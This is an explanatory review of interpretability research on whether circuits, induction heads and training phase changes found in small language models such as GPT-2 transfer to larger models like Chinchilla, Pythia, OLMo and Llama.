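GPT-2 medium answers questions about the colours of objects in much the same way as it performs indirect object identification (IOI). Duplicate-token and induction heads detect that an object's name, such as "pencil", occurs twice. Content-gatherer heads then collect information about which object the question concerns, and mover heads copy a colour to the output. The repetition points to the object whose colour the model should copy, whereas in IOI it marks the name to avoid. Of the 32 heads that mattered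 most in either task, 25 (78%) were important in both. This overlap is between two tasks in the same model, not between models of different sizes.

Circuits for different tasks don't always share many components. In GPT-2 medium, the greater-than circuit shares only 3 of its 18 components with the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit. However, its general structure matches that of the greater-than circuit in GPT-2 small. In both, attention heads carry the start year and late MLPs compare it with possible answers.

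The S-inhibition heads were active on Colored Objects but spread their attention across all the colours, so they didn't help the mover heads choose. The negative mover was mostly idle. From the IOI circuit, Merullo and colleagues predicted that making these heads attend to the two wrong colours would fix many of the errors. They forced three S-inhibition heads and the negative mover to do so:

| Heads changed | Accuracy |
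|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover only | 78.1% |
| S-inhibition heads only | 81.5% |
| Both | 93.7% |

The intervention introduced no new mistakes, but it isn't a practical repair because the researchers had to specify which colours were wrong. As the circuit predicted, the later mover heads attended less to the wrong colours and contributed about three times as much to the right answer. So the connection between S-inhibition heads and mover heads works on sentences very different from those in which Wang's team found it.

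The overlap in heads may not last as models grow. A preliminary analysis compared the ten heads with the largest direct effects on each task. Five heads appeared on both lists in GPT-2 large (774 million parameters), but none did in GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion). However, five of the ten IOI heads in GPT-2 XL played the same role in both tasks, four as movers and one as a negative mover. With more heads available, a model can apparently use different ones for similar functions.

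### Circuit analysis in a 70-billion-parameter model

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, applied the same kind of analysis to Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. Using multiple-choice questions, they studied how the model outputs the right letter once it has identified the right answer. They didn't try to explain how it recalls the facts.

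There was no small-model circuit to compare, because smaller versions of Chinchilla couldn't answer multiple-choice questions. When choosing the letter of the correct answer from four options, the 7-billion-parameter version scored 26%, about the same as guessing, while the 70-billion version scored 68%. When Lieberum and colleagues instead used the probability the model assigned to the text of each answer, the 7-billion version scored 32%. It seems to have had some of the knowledge but not the ability to match an answer to its letter. The researchers suspect this is because multiple-choice questions are rare in training data, not because the matching is inherently hard.

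The methods worked at this size. Out of more than 5,000 attention heads and MLP layers, 45 accounted for 80% of the positive direct effects on the right letter's score. Copying the outputs of all 45 from one question into another recovered most of the accuracy. Lieberum and colleagues sorted the heads among them by where they attend:

- Correct-letter heads attend to the letter of the right answer and raise its score.
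- Single-letter heads mostly attend to one fixed letter.
- Uniform heads attend about equally to all four.
- Amplification heads attend to the last few tokens, and may strengthen information that is already there.

Earlier in the model, content-gatherer heads collect information from the text of the right answer and pass it to the correct-letter heads. Merullo and colleagues borrowed the name for heads that play a similar role in GPT-2 medium, so a description from a 70-billion-parameter model helped explain one about 200 times smaller. Known mechanisms weren't always a good guide, however. The larger model's correct-letter heads attend to the letters themselves. This rules out the mechanism one might have expected by analogy with induction heads, in which the model stores each letter with its answer's text and fetches it from there.

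The heads were easier to find than to explain. A head sets its attention by comparing a query vector from the current position with key vectors from earlier ones. Lieberum and colleagues reduced the queries and keys of the correct-letter heads to three dimensions without losing performance. They guessed that these dimensions encode an item's place in a list, such as second or third.

They then tested this by changing the questions. Using different punctuation between the options, or removing the introductory sentence, made little difference. But when random capitals replaced A, B, C and D, the three-dimensional version recovered only a third to a half of the performance, as measured by loss, so the dimensions must partly encode the particular letters. With the labels 1, 2, 3 and 4, Chinchilla itself did poorly and the correct-letter heads didn't seem to contribute.

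The explanation held for ordinary questions but only partly for others. This can't be attributed to size, since the greater-than circuit in GPT-2 small also failed to cover closely related prompts. The 70-billion-parameter study gives good evidence that the methods for locating important attention heads still work at that size. It gives weaker evidence about whole circuits, because it examines mainly the last few steps of the circuit and leaves parts of its diagram unverified.

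### Other model families

Models of about the same size can differ a good deal. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, compared Pythia-1B with OLMo 1B and OLMoE, a model that has 7 billion parameters but uses only about 1 billion for each token. Xu chose heads by where they attended, disabled each group and measured how often the right name was still the model's top choice in IOI:

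| Model | Accuracy before | Previous-token heads disabled | S-inhibition heads disabled | Name movers disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 90.4% | −82 points | −33 points | +7 points |
| OLMo 1B | 87.8% | +6 points | −32 points | −17 points |
| OLMoE | 58.6% | +26 points | +1 point | −18 points |

A different group of attention heads mattered most in each model. On the greater-than task, disabling five heads that attended to the start year cut Pythia's accuracy by 69 points but OLMo's by only 1.

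These results don't necessarily mean that the models use different algorithms. In GPT-2 small, disabling the name movers also does little harm, because backup heads take over. When Xu disabled the name movers and S-inhibition heads together in Pythia-1B, the average logit difference fell from 4.00 to −0.47, so the model preferred the wrong name on average. This fits Wang's circuit better than the results of disabling one group at a time do. The results also depend on the measure used. Disabling OLMoE's S-inhibition heads left its accuracy unchanged but reduced the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95.

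Xu's set-up is also a reason for caution. Xu reports that GPT-2 small prefers the right name in only 57% of sentences and concludes that it can't do IOI, whereas Wang and colleagues measured 99.3%. Xu's paper is better evidence that the importance of each kind of head varies between model families of similar size than that the original circuit fails to transfer.

Researchers have also studied IOI in models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, though often to answer other questions. Venkatesh used it as the main task for comparing Pythia and Qwen models. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) included it in *MIB*, a benchmark that covers models from GPT-2 small to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. *MIB* ranks methods for finding circuits and doesn't compare circuits across models. Mueller and colleagues note that GPT-2 small may use qualitatively different mechanisms from larger models.

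IOI also isn't an equally clean test in every model. In their tests, GPT-2 small produced the right name 92% of the time and Llama only 71%. Llama may still distinguish the names well but sometimes prefer a word such as "the". Repeating Tigges's three measurements in a model of this size would test more directly whether the algorithm survives.

### When the same algorithm on different heads is enough

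A circuit that keeps its steps but moves to other heads in a larger model is still very useful for understanding that model, because researchers know what kinds of heads to look for and how those heads should affect each other. Merullo and colleagues used this knowledge to predict how GPT-2 medium's mover heads would respond. The IOI circuit mostly holds up on Trott's functional axis.

Heads with the same basic function can affect the answer in opposite ways in different models, so an engineer who wants to change a model's behaviour would have to test the effect again in each one. In GPT-2 small, blocking the negative name movers' direct effect on the output raises the logit difference. The corresponding heads in Pythia help, so the same edit would make that model worse.

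A monitor that tracks particular heads would transfer even less well. Its designers would have to find the right heads in every new model, and again after further training, since heads can lose their roles while the model's performance stays the same.

The main problem with basing safety claims on a circuit is that it may be incomplete. Ruling out a second, hidden route to an answer requires a complete account, which Wang and colleagues didn't have even for GPT-2 small. Finding the familiar steps in a larger model doesn't show that the model has no other way to reach the answer.

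## Induction heads: present at every size, less central in larger models

Researchers have found induction heads in models ranging from two-layer toy transformers to those with 66 billion parameters. The stronger claim that these heads account for most of a model's in-context learning has held up less well. The best evidence for it came from very small models and relied on one of two common measures of in-context learning. On the other measure, a different kind of head matters more, especially in larger models.

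### How two heads continue a repeated sequence

Suppose a text contains "The Dursleys", and the tokenizer splits the name into "Durs" and "leys". Later the text reads "The Durs", and the model has to predict the next token. Two heads in different layers can do this together:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head at the first "leys" attends one position back. It adds information to the residual stream at "leys" that the token before it was "Durs".
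2. In a later layer, the induction head at the second "Durs" compares the current token with this stored information at every earlier position. It finds a match at "leys" and attends there.
3. The induction head copies the token it attends to, which raises the logit of "leys".

The rule works for any pair of tokens, including random ones that never occur together in the training data, but it can also cause mistakes. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, compared models before and after these heads formed, using the opening of the first Harry Potter book. After the heads formed, the models were better at completing "Dursleys" but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed every earlier "Mrs".

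An ordinary one-layer transformer can't have induction heads, because nothing has yet told "leys" what came before it. Olsson and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the architecture. They let each head blend the key at position *j*, the vector that determines whether other positions attend to it, with the key at the position before:

*k*ⱼ ← σ(α)*k*ⱼ + (1 − σ(α))*k*ⱼ₋₁

The model learns α during training, and σ converts it to a number between 0 and 1. With this change, even one-layer models became much better at using earlier text, and deeper models improved earlier in training than usual.

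GPT-2's induction heads seem to have another way of finding the token after the first "Durs". An earlier head at the second "Durs" finds the first one and copies its position. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one and attends there. The models that Olsson's group trained can't do this because they don't add position information to the residual stream.

### The induction score

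To find induction heads, researchers give a model a sequence of *N* random tokens followed by the same sequence again. In the notation of *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026), a head's induction score is

*I* = (1/(*N* − 1)) Σ *a*(*i*, *i* − *N* + 1), summed from *i* = *N* + 1 to 2*N* − 1

where *a*(*i*, *j*) is the attention weight from position *i* to position *j*. The token at position *i* in the second copy also occurs at *i* − *N* in the first, so *i* − *N* + 1 is the position of the token that followed it. In the sequence A B C D E A B C D E, for example, the score counts how much the second B attends to the first C. A head that always put all its attention in the right place would score 1. Random tokens ensure that the model can't rely on phrases it has memorised.

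The score, which some papers call the prefix-matching score, measures only where a head attends. Olsson and colleagues also required the head to raise the logit of the token it attends to, but many later studies measure only attention.

### Evidence that the heads exist at every size

Olsson's group studied 34 transformers, from one-layer models to one with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. Induction heads formed in every model with more than one layer, during a short period early in training. Induction scores for eight small open models in *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) ranged from 0.869 in Pythia-70M to 0.978 in Pythia-160M, compared with about 0.011 for a random head. Yin and Steinhardt found similar induction scores at all sizes in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

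The largest model in these studies is OPT-66B, a 66-billion-parameter model from Meta with 4,608 attention heads. *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) found a small set of heads in the model's upper layers that both attended to the right places and copied tokens.

This is good evidence that the heads recur, although the share of induction done by a few heads varies between families such as Pythia and Qwen. It is much weaker evidence of what they contribute. Among the eight small models, those with a higher top score didn't reliably gain more from context. Disabling the MLP in the top induction head's layer also impaired copying about as much as disabling the head itself, or more.

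### The claim about in-context learning

A model shows in-context learning when it uses its prompt to get better at something, without any change to its weights. Researchers measure this in two ways. Few-shot accuracy is how often a model gets a task right after seeing a few solved examples. The token-loss difference, which Olsson and colleagues used, is how much lower the model's loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. They chose this measure because it doesn't depend on which tasks are selected.

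Their hypothesis was that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models. To do that, the heads would need to do more than copy exact tokens. They would have to match things that are merely similar, so that an earlier phrase in French could help predict its English translation. Olsson and colleagues made six arguments, and rated how strongly each supported the claim that induction heads do *most* of the work:

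| Argument | Evidence | Small attention-only models | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | In-context learning improves sharply while induction heads are forming | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
| Changed architecture | When induction heads can form more easily, in-context learning improves earlier | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
| Ablation | Removing induction heads greatly reduces in-context learning | Strong, causal | No experiments |
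| Examples | Some induction heads also translate or match abstract patterns | Not rated | Plausible |
| Mechanism | The weights of small models show how the heads work | Weak, mechanistic | Not rated |
| Continuity | Small and large models look alike on all these measurements | Not rated | By analogy |

In the 13-billion-parameter model, one head attended to the matching words in English, French and German versions of a sentence. Another handled lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. At each colon, this head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same type. Both heads also copied random sequences, so they met the strict definition of an induction head.

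The strongest evidence came from ablations, which suggested that induction heads produced almost all in-context learning in small attention-only models. But the group had no ablations for its full-scale models, and it warned that its evidence for them was mainly correlational and could be confounded. Larger models have more heads, so other useful combinations of heads might form at the same time as induction heads and produce much of the in-context learning. The group also thought its evidence was stronger for the point when induction heads form than for the end of training, since the mechanism could change later while the token-loss difference stayed the same.

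### Early tests in larger models

Bansal and colleagues looked for the parts of OPT-66B that matter for 14 language tasks, such as answering science questions. They estimated each attention head's importance from gradients, which indicate how sensitive the loss is to the head's output. They then removed heads in steps of 10%, starting with the least important. Average accuracy barely changed until about 70% of the heads had been removed.

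Induction heads tended to be among the important heads. When the researchers removed the least important 20% of heads, the rest still accounted for most of the total induction score. The total began to fall steeply only after they had removed 40%. Heads that mattered when the prompt contained examples had higher induction scores than heads that mattered without examples.

This overlap doesn't show that the induction behaviour makes the heads important, because Bansal and colleagues never removed the induction heads as a group. Their results also suggest that the model could lose some of its induction capacity without much harm. With five examples in the prompt, its accuracy fell by only 4 percentage points after they removed 60% of the heads and 20% of the MLP layers.

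Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, did remove the heads directly. They tested Llama-3-8B, which has 1,024 heads, and InternLM2-20B, which has 2,304. In one task, the model saw four-letter sequences with the label "Foo" if they repeated a pair of letters, as in "X H X H", and "Bar" otherwise. It then had to label a new sequence. Guessing gives 50%. With ten examples, the models scored as follows:

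| Heads replaced with their average output | Llama-3-8B | InternLM2-20B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3% | 88.1% |
| Top 1% by induction score | 59.7% | 73.4% |
| Random 1% from the same layers | 85.9% | 86.9% |
| Top 3% by induction score | 51.5% | 72.5% |
| Random 3% from the same layers | 79.7% | 84.1% |

They also left the heads in place and blocked only the attention that fits the induction pattern, such as attention from one label to earlier ones. This hurt performance about as much as removing the heads did in Llama, and often more in InternLM2. On ordinary language tasks, removing induction heads usually reduced the benefit of examples much more than removing random heads did. In judging whether a sentence is subjective, for example, Llama lost 63.8% of the benefit when they removed the top 1% of induction heads and 11.8% when they removed random heads.

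These results seemed to confirm that induction heads are essential for few-shot learning in models of 8 and 20 billion parameters. The larger model's performance fell less on this task, but size isn't necessarily the reason because the two models come from different families. More seriously, some of the heads with high induction scores may also have another function, and the experiment couldn't show which function mattered.

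### Function vector heads

To complete the prompt "hot: cold, tall: short, early:", a model has to infer that the task is to find opposites. Eric Todd and colleagues, and separately Roee Hendel and colleagues, found that models form a compact representation of the task. If a researcher extracts this representation, called a function vector, and adds it to the model's activations on another prompt, the model will often do the task even when that prompt contains no useful examples. The attention heads that produce function vectors are called function vector heads.

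Yin and Steinhardt used Todd's method to score every head in their 12 models:

1. Average the head's output over many prompts for one task, each with ten solved examples.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that they no longer show what the task is.
3. Run the shuffled prompt, but replace the head's output with the average from the first step.
4. Subtract the model's original probability for the right answer on the shuffled prompt from its new one.

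A high score means that the head's output alone carries enough information about the task to help the model recover. Yin and Steinhardt scored heads on 26 tasks and used 19 other tasks to test the effect of removing the heads. They studied seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the four sizes of GPT-2, and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

The two kinds of head are mostly distinct. In seven of the models, no head was in the top 2% for both scores, and in the others the overlap was 5–15%. Function vector heads also tended to be in slightly later layers. But the two scores were related. In most models, the top function vector heads scored higher on induction than 90–95% of all heads, and the top induction heads ranked similarly high on the function vector score.

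Yin and Steinhardt found, as Crosbie and Shutova had, that removing the heads with the highest induction scores reduced few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads. They then repeated the test but kept any head whose function vector score was in the top 2%. In models above 1 billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads did about as little damage as removing random heads. Removing function vector heads while keeping the top 2% of induction heads still greatly reduced accuracy.

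This suggests that much of the earlier damage came from removing a few heads with both functions. The gap between the effects of removing each kind of head widened as models grew. In Pythia-70M the effects were similar, so someone who studied only that model would have overestimated the importance of induction heads in larger ones.

The comparison has some limitations. The function vector score already measures whether a head's output helps with few-shot tasks, while the induction score measures attention on random tokens, so it's less surprising that removing heads with high function vector scores hurts few-shot accuracy, even on new tasks. Pythia-70M also had very low function vector scores. Yin and Steinhardt suggest it may be too small to develop function vector heads, in which case the comparison at that size is partly between induction heads and a mechanism the model barely has. Function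 vector scores also didn't rise steadily with model size, although the effect of removing the heads did.

Other heads may also take over when a researcher removes the induction heads. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), removing the five strongest induction heads reduced the gain from repeated random text by only 4.7% in GPT-2 medium and 3.6% in GPT-2 large (774 million parameters), compared with 63.7% in another model. Five heads are a smaller share of a larger model, which may explain part of the difference. Still, the result shows that a small ablation effect doesn't mean the heads do nothing, even on the task that defines them. Yin and Steinhardt removed up to 20% of all heads, which leaves fewer heads that could take over but doesn't rule out that some did.

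### Why the choice of measure matters so much

Yin and Steinhardt also repeated their ablations with Olsson's measure and got nearly the opposite result. Above about 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced the token-loss difference more than removing function vector heads, although the gap narrowed as models grew. In the smallest models, removing either kind did not have much more effect than removing random heads. So the two groups can reach different conclusions about which heads drive in-context learning even if they agree on the experimental results.

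The token-loss difference is also a poor measure of how few-shot ability changes with model size. Olsson and colleagues found that it ended up at roughly 0.4 nats, a unit of loss, in models of many different sizes. Larger models are generally much better at learning tasks from examples, so this measure must not capture most of that improvement.

In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) found the same split between the two measures in models they trained with up to 3 billion parameters. Their loss measurements at each position in a text help explain the split. Removing function vector heads from the ordinary 3-billion-parameter model increased the loss from early in the text, and the effect then largely levelled off. Removing induction heads did more harm later, where there was more to copy.

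The token-loss difference subtracts one position's loss from another's, so it misses damage that is equal at both. Suppose removing a group of heads increases the loss by 0.3 at both the 50th and 500th tokens. The model is clearly worse, but its token-loss difference hasn't changed. In the ordinary 3-billion-parameter model, removing function vector heads did more damage than removing induction heads, even late in the text, yet removing induction heads reduced the token-loss difference more.

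Kapl's group also trained one model that grew from four layers by duplicating them during training, and another that applied a block of layers twice each time it ran. Both depended more on induction heads than the ordinary model did, for few-shot performance as well as for the token-loss difference. In the model that grew, ten of the twelve strongest induction heads came from two heads in the original four layers. All three models had the same depth at the end of training and had seen the same text, so a model's reliance on induction heads doesn't depend only on its size. Function vector heads still mattered more for few-shot performance in all three.

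### Training a model not to copy

Many function vector heads began as induction heads, while no head changed in the other direction. This is Yin and Steinhardt's main evidence that induction heads are a stepping stone to function vector heads. But some function vector heads never behaved like induction heads, and watching heads change doesn't show that one stage is necessary for the next. Yin and Steinhardt suggested testing this by removing induction heads during training.

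Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tried something similar with a training method they call Hapax. A language model normally learns from its prediction of every token, but Hapax ignores the prediction of a token if that token and the one before it have already occurred as a pair in the text. The model gets no direct reward for copying the second token of a repeated pair. Hapax ignored the predictions for 31.7% of the 41.7 billion training tokens.

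Two models with 1 billion parameters started from the same weights, and one was trained normally and the other with Hapax. The Hapax model's accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower. Ignoring the same number of tokens at random had almost no effect on copying in the first 5,000 steps, so the drop wasn't just due to having fewer tokens to learn from.

The main test used 34 few-shot tasks that require an answer the model can't normally find in the prompt, such as naming a country's capital. Some of these tasks have few possible answers, however, so the right one may appear among the examples by chance. Şahin and colleagues therefore ran a second version in which it never did:

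| | Normal training | Hapax |
|---|---|---|
| Heads whose induction score ever exceeded 0.8, out of 128 | 12 | 1 |
| Accuracy with ordinary examples | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| Accuracy when no example has the right answer | 15.1% | 22.1% |

Function vector heads still developed in the Hapax model and still mattered for these tasks. A comparison at 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends. These results weaken the stepping-stone idea, because the usual burst of strong induction heads doesn't seem necessary for few-shot learning.

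The Hapax model's lead in the second version is less impressive because its training discouraged repetition, which is probably an advantage when the right answer is never in the prompt. On three tasks with whole sentences as input, it scored 9.4% against the normal model's 39.2% with ordinary examples, and 18.1% against 4.7% when no example had the right answer. Accuracy was also low overall, and one strong induction head remained, so the experiment can't show that a model with no induction heads would learn these tasks.

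Hapax also supports the explanation that the two measures disagree because the token-loss difference mostly reflects how well a model copies. The normal model's token-loss difference rose suddenly during training, while the Hapax model's got worse. When Şahin and colleagues included only tokens that neither model could predict by copying, the sudden rise disappeared and the two models were statistically indistinguishable.

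### Copying meanings instead of tokens

Even if exact copying isn't essential for most few-shot tasks, a version of Olsson's idea could still be right, because heads might copy meanings. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found evidence of this in four models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters: Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B. They propose that models copy text by two routes at once: token induction heads copy one token at a time, as in the Dursley example, and concept induction heads copy the meaning of a whole word, even if it spans several tokens.

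The word "waxwing", for example, might consist of the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". When a model is about to repeat it, a token induction head attends to "w", the next token to copy. A concept induction head attends to "wing", the last token, where the model tends to store the meaning of the whole word. To find concept induction heads, Feucht and colleagues took each head's output just before the model repeated a word and patched it into a prompt where the word hadn't occurred earlier. They checked whether this made the word's *second* token more likely, because a head that only copies the next token shouldn't have that effect.

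Few heads scored highly for both kinds of copying, and the two scores weren't correlated. When the researchers removed token induction heads from Llama-2-7B, it could no longer copy nonsense but could still translate words and give synonyms. Removing concept induction heads did the reverse. Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B behaved similarly, but removing token induction heads gave less clear results in Pythia-6.9B.

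With 32 token induction heads removed, Llama-2-7B paraphrased a sentence when the prompt required an exact copy. Llama-3-8B did the same with code, replacing a four-line Python loop with a single line intended to do the same thing. Both models could still copy the meaning of a text after partly losing the ability to copy its tokens.

In translation, concept induction heads carry the meaning of the word and function vector heads carry the language to translate it into, although in both Llama models the same head had the highest score for each type. Feucht and colleagues showed the difference by patching heads between translation prompts in Llama-2-7B. When they patched concept induction heads from a Spanish–Italian prompt about "child" into a Japanese–Chinese prompt about another word, the model produced the Chinese for "child". Patching function vector heads changed the language of the answer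 but not its meaning.

This partly supports Olsson's view that large models use a looser form of induction to do more than literal copying. But Olsson's examples were heads that did both literal copying and looser induction, whereas Feucht and colleagues found that mostly different heads do each. Feucht and colleagues didn't test any small models, so their results don't show whether concept induction heads become more important with size or are just easier to miss in a model like GPT-2 small.

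### Why this finding transferred better than most

Copying is useful to models of every size. Nearly a third of the tokens in Şahin's training data were the second token of a pair that had already occurred in the text, so even a small model can reduce its loss greatly by learning to copy. The mechanism is also simple enough for a two-layer model to learn. Michaud's account of scaling implies that a skill this common should be among the first that any model learns, and there is no reason for a larger model to lose it.

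The finding also holds across sizes partly because of how researchers define the heads. The repeated-token test works in any transformer, regardless of which layer a head is in or how it finds the earlier token, so GPT-2's heads count even if they use stored positions. This makes the finding much more robust than a claim about a particular head, but also less informative. Of the ten heads with the highest induction scores in each model, two in Şahin's normal model and six in the Hapax model lowered the score of the token they should have copied.

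The claim about in-context learning was more likely to fail at larger scale because it concerned how much of that learning induction heads account for, which depends on what else the model can do. A two-layer attention-only model has hardly any other way to use earlier text, whereas a model with a thousand attention heads can have induction heads and still do most few-shot tasks by other means.

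## Are abrupt changes in training still abrupt in larger models?

Induction heads form so quickly that Olsson and colleagues could see the effect in the training loss, the model's average prediction error. The loss usually falls steeply at first and then more and more slowly, but in models with more than one layer, they found a short bump in the curve. They called this period a phase change, by analogy with melting ice.

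The term covers three changes, all between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. A component appears, shown by a jump in some heads' induction scores. A skill improves, shown by a rise in the token-loss difference from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4. The total loss also has a bump. In a larger model, any one of these changes could become gradual while the others stay abrupt.

Olsson's group cared about abrupt changes partly because a dangerous behaviour that appears suddenly gives developers little warning. Most detailed accounts of abrupt learning come from small or toy models, including toy networks trained on modular addition that suddenly generalise long after memorising their training examples.

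### The original evidence from large models

Olsson and colleagues studied six full-scale models, with 13 million to 13 billion parameters (not counting embeddings). All six showed the same sharp increase in the token-loss difference and formed induction heads early in training. In the larger models, the change came perhaps 1–2% of the way through.

Their evidence that the change was sudden in the full-scale models is weaker. They saved 200 snapshots of each small model, one every 50 steps, but only 14 or 15 of each full-scale model, at step counts that doubled each time. One snapshot came at 2.15 billion tokens and the next at about 4.3 billion, or somewhat later in the two largest models. The window therefore contains at most one snapshot of any full-scale model, and a change spread evenly over 2 billion tokens would look much the same as one that took a few hundred steps. They acknowledged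 that the shape of these curves is harder to judge.

The researchers ruled out some other explanations. No scheduled change to the training settings explained the bump, and small models trained only on books went through the same transition. But they trained each model only once, and models that shared a dataset saw the same text in the same order.

Before the phase change, the larger models' loss fell faster than the smaller models' when measured against the logarithm of the number of tokens, but afterwards it fell more slowly. Olsson's group had no explanation for this difference.

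### Timing and steepness across model sizes

Trott's experiment is a better test of the effect of size, because it used nine separately trained Pythia models at each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. It followed previous-token heads, which induction heads usually rely on. Trott gave the models sentences from ten short stories and calculated each head's average attention to the preceding token:

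*R* = (1/(*n* − 1)) Σ *A*(*i*, *i* − 1), summed from *i* = 2 to *n*

Here *n* is the number of tokens in the sentence and *A*(*i*, *j*) is the attention from token *i* to token *j*. At every size, the highest score began to rise sharply after roughly 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. A single curve fitted to all 36 models accounted for 95% of the variation.

In the larger models, the rise started slightly earlier, was steeper and reached a higher peak. One would expect the opposite if abrupt changes became more gradual with size. But the largest model had only 410 million parameters, and the later part of the rise is poorly resolved because only four of the 16 checkpoints came after step 1,000.

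Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, covered a wider range of sizes. They trained GPT-2-style models with 50 million, 125 million and 350 million parameters, and added Pythia models with up to 7 billion. In their own models they varied the batch size *B*, the number of text sequences the model processes before each update of its weights, and the context size *C*, the length of each sequence in tokens. To date the change, they fitted straight segments to each model's induction score and took the first bend as the point of emergence. The number of updates before this point was approximately

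*U* = *T* / (*B*^0.37 × *C*^0.62)

where *T* is a constant of about 570,000. Each update covers *B* × *C* tokens, so the number of tokens is

*N* = *T* × *B*^0.63 × *C*^0.38

Doubling the batch size makes induction heads form about 23% earlier when measured in updates, but 55% later when measured in tokens. The token counts predicted by the formula had a correlation of 0.986 with the observed counts. Model size was the only factor in the initial formula that didn't significantly improve the prediction.

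This doesn't quite match Trott's finding that larger models start earlier. The two studies followed different heads. Trott also used nine runs per size, and so could detect a small shift that Aoyama and colleagues might have missed, since they trained most of their models only once. Neither study found that larger models form these heads later.

The formula also suggests that the familiar figure of 2 billion tokens reflects how EleutherAI trained Pythia more than it reflects language models in general. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, put the change at about 64 million tokens in some of their own GPT-2-style models, compared with 2 billion in Pythia. Changing the batch size changed when it happened. Anyone comparing a small model trained with small batches to a large model trained with large ones would find a big difference in timing,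 and could easily attribute it to model size.

Pythia's word probabilities predict how long people spend reading each word increasingly well until about 2 billion tokens of training, and then less well. Earlier researchers suspected that this amount of text was itself the threshold for the decline. Aoyama and Wilcox found that in their own models, the peak moved with the phase change on three of four sets of reading data.

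How steeply the induction score rises depends on the training data. Aoyama and colleagues kept the batch and context sizes fixed and varied the share of training sequences that contained a repeated pair of tokens. Fewer repeats made the rise more gradual but had no significant effect on when it began. When only 30% of the sequences had a repeat, induction heads never formed. A model of any size could therefore learn to copy abruptly or gradually, depending on its training data.

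### Why the heads form suddenly

A toy model gives the clearest view of what happens during the jump. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied a two-layer transformer that sees a list of labeled items and then has to repeat the label of one of them. Under simplifying assumptions, such as starting with all the weights at zero, they proved that training can change only 19 independent quantities, however large the model is. In practice only three of these grew much, and the loss dropped as they did. These three correspond to the three steps of the Dursley example, with an item and its label in place of "Durs" and "leys". When the researchers allowed only these three to change, the loss followed almost the same curve. They also proved that the three emerge in a fixed order, and that the total time this takes grows with the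 square of the context length.

The last result doesn't seem to hold for models trained on ordinary text. It implies that doubling the context should make induction heads take about four times as long to form, but in the formula from Aoyama and colleagues, doubling the context reduces the number of updates needed by 35%. They discuss a similar conflict with another artificial task. A longer context makes the right token harder to find, but in natural text it also contains more repeats and gives the model more tokens to learn from in each update. In their experiments, these benefits outweighed the added difficulty.

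In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) looked for the training text responsible for the jump in Pythia models with 14 million to 160 million parameters. They used influence functions, which estimate how much a head's induction score would change if one training sample counted slightly more. The most influential samples were often highly repetitive, such as XML, LaTeX, and meaningless strings that repeat the same few characters.

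They then retrained the models to check these estimates. Removing the most influential samples, at most 10% of the total, made the heads form later or kept their scores lower, while duplicating those samples made the heads form sooner. Removing or duplicating random samples had little effect. All the retrained models eventually reached similar induction scores.

The influential samples were spread evenly rather than clustered just before the jump, which suggests that a burst of repetitive text did not trigger it. Chen and colleagues also replaced the influential samples from steps 1,400–1,500 with others from before or after that window, and these worked too. The score still rose when they ignored 95% of the samples in the window. They conclude that the model steadily accumulates what it needs, and that the score jumps once the model has seen enough.

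On this account, a component can change abruptly even if what the model is learning from does not. The evidence for steady accumulation covers only a stretch of training around the jump, because calculating influence for the whole run would have taken too much compute. The researchers also traced influential samples in OLMo-2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, but didn't have the compute to retrain those models and test the samples' effects.

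Synthetic text based on the 14-million-parameter model's influential samples raised induction scores by 10–16% at all four Pythia sizes. In the 160-million-parameter model, it worked better than synthetic text based on that model's own influential samples. So a small model can be a good guide to which data will help a somewhat larger one form induction heads.

### Induction heads and attention sinks

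Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, compared how induction heads and attention sinks form during training in Pythia-1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. An attention sink forms when many heads begin to direct much of their attention to one token, here the first, whatever its content.

Xu describes the earlier work as limited to models of at most 100 million parameters, but Olsson's largest model had 13 billion. Xu's study therefore doesn't extend the phase-change claim to larger models. It adds a comparison across training data and architectures, and a second kind of change.

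For each head, Xu divided its attention to a target position by its average attention elsewhere. A head counted as a strong induction head if this ratio was at least 50, and as a sink head if the ratio for the first token was at least 30. The table gives the number of training tokens at the first checkpoint that met each condition:

| | Pythia-1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least three strong induction heads | 6 billion | 23 billion | 20 billion |
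| At least 10% of heads are sink heads | 6 billion | 264 billion | 41 billion |
| At least 50% of heads are sink heads | 300 billion | 264 billion | 419 billion |
| Share of sink heads at the end | 57.8% | 80.9% | 75.8% |

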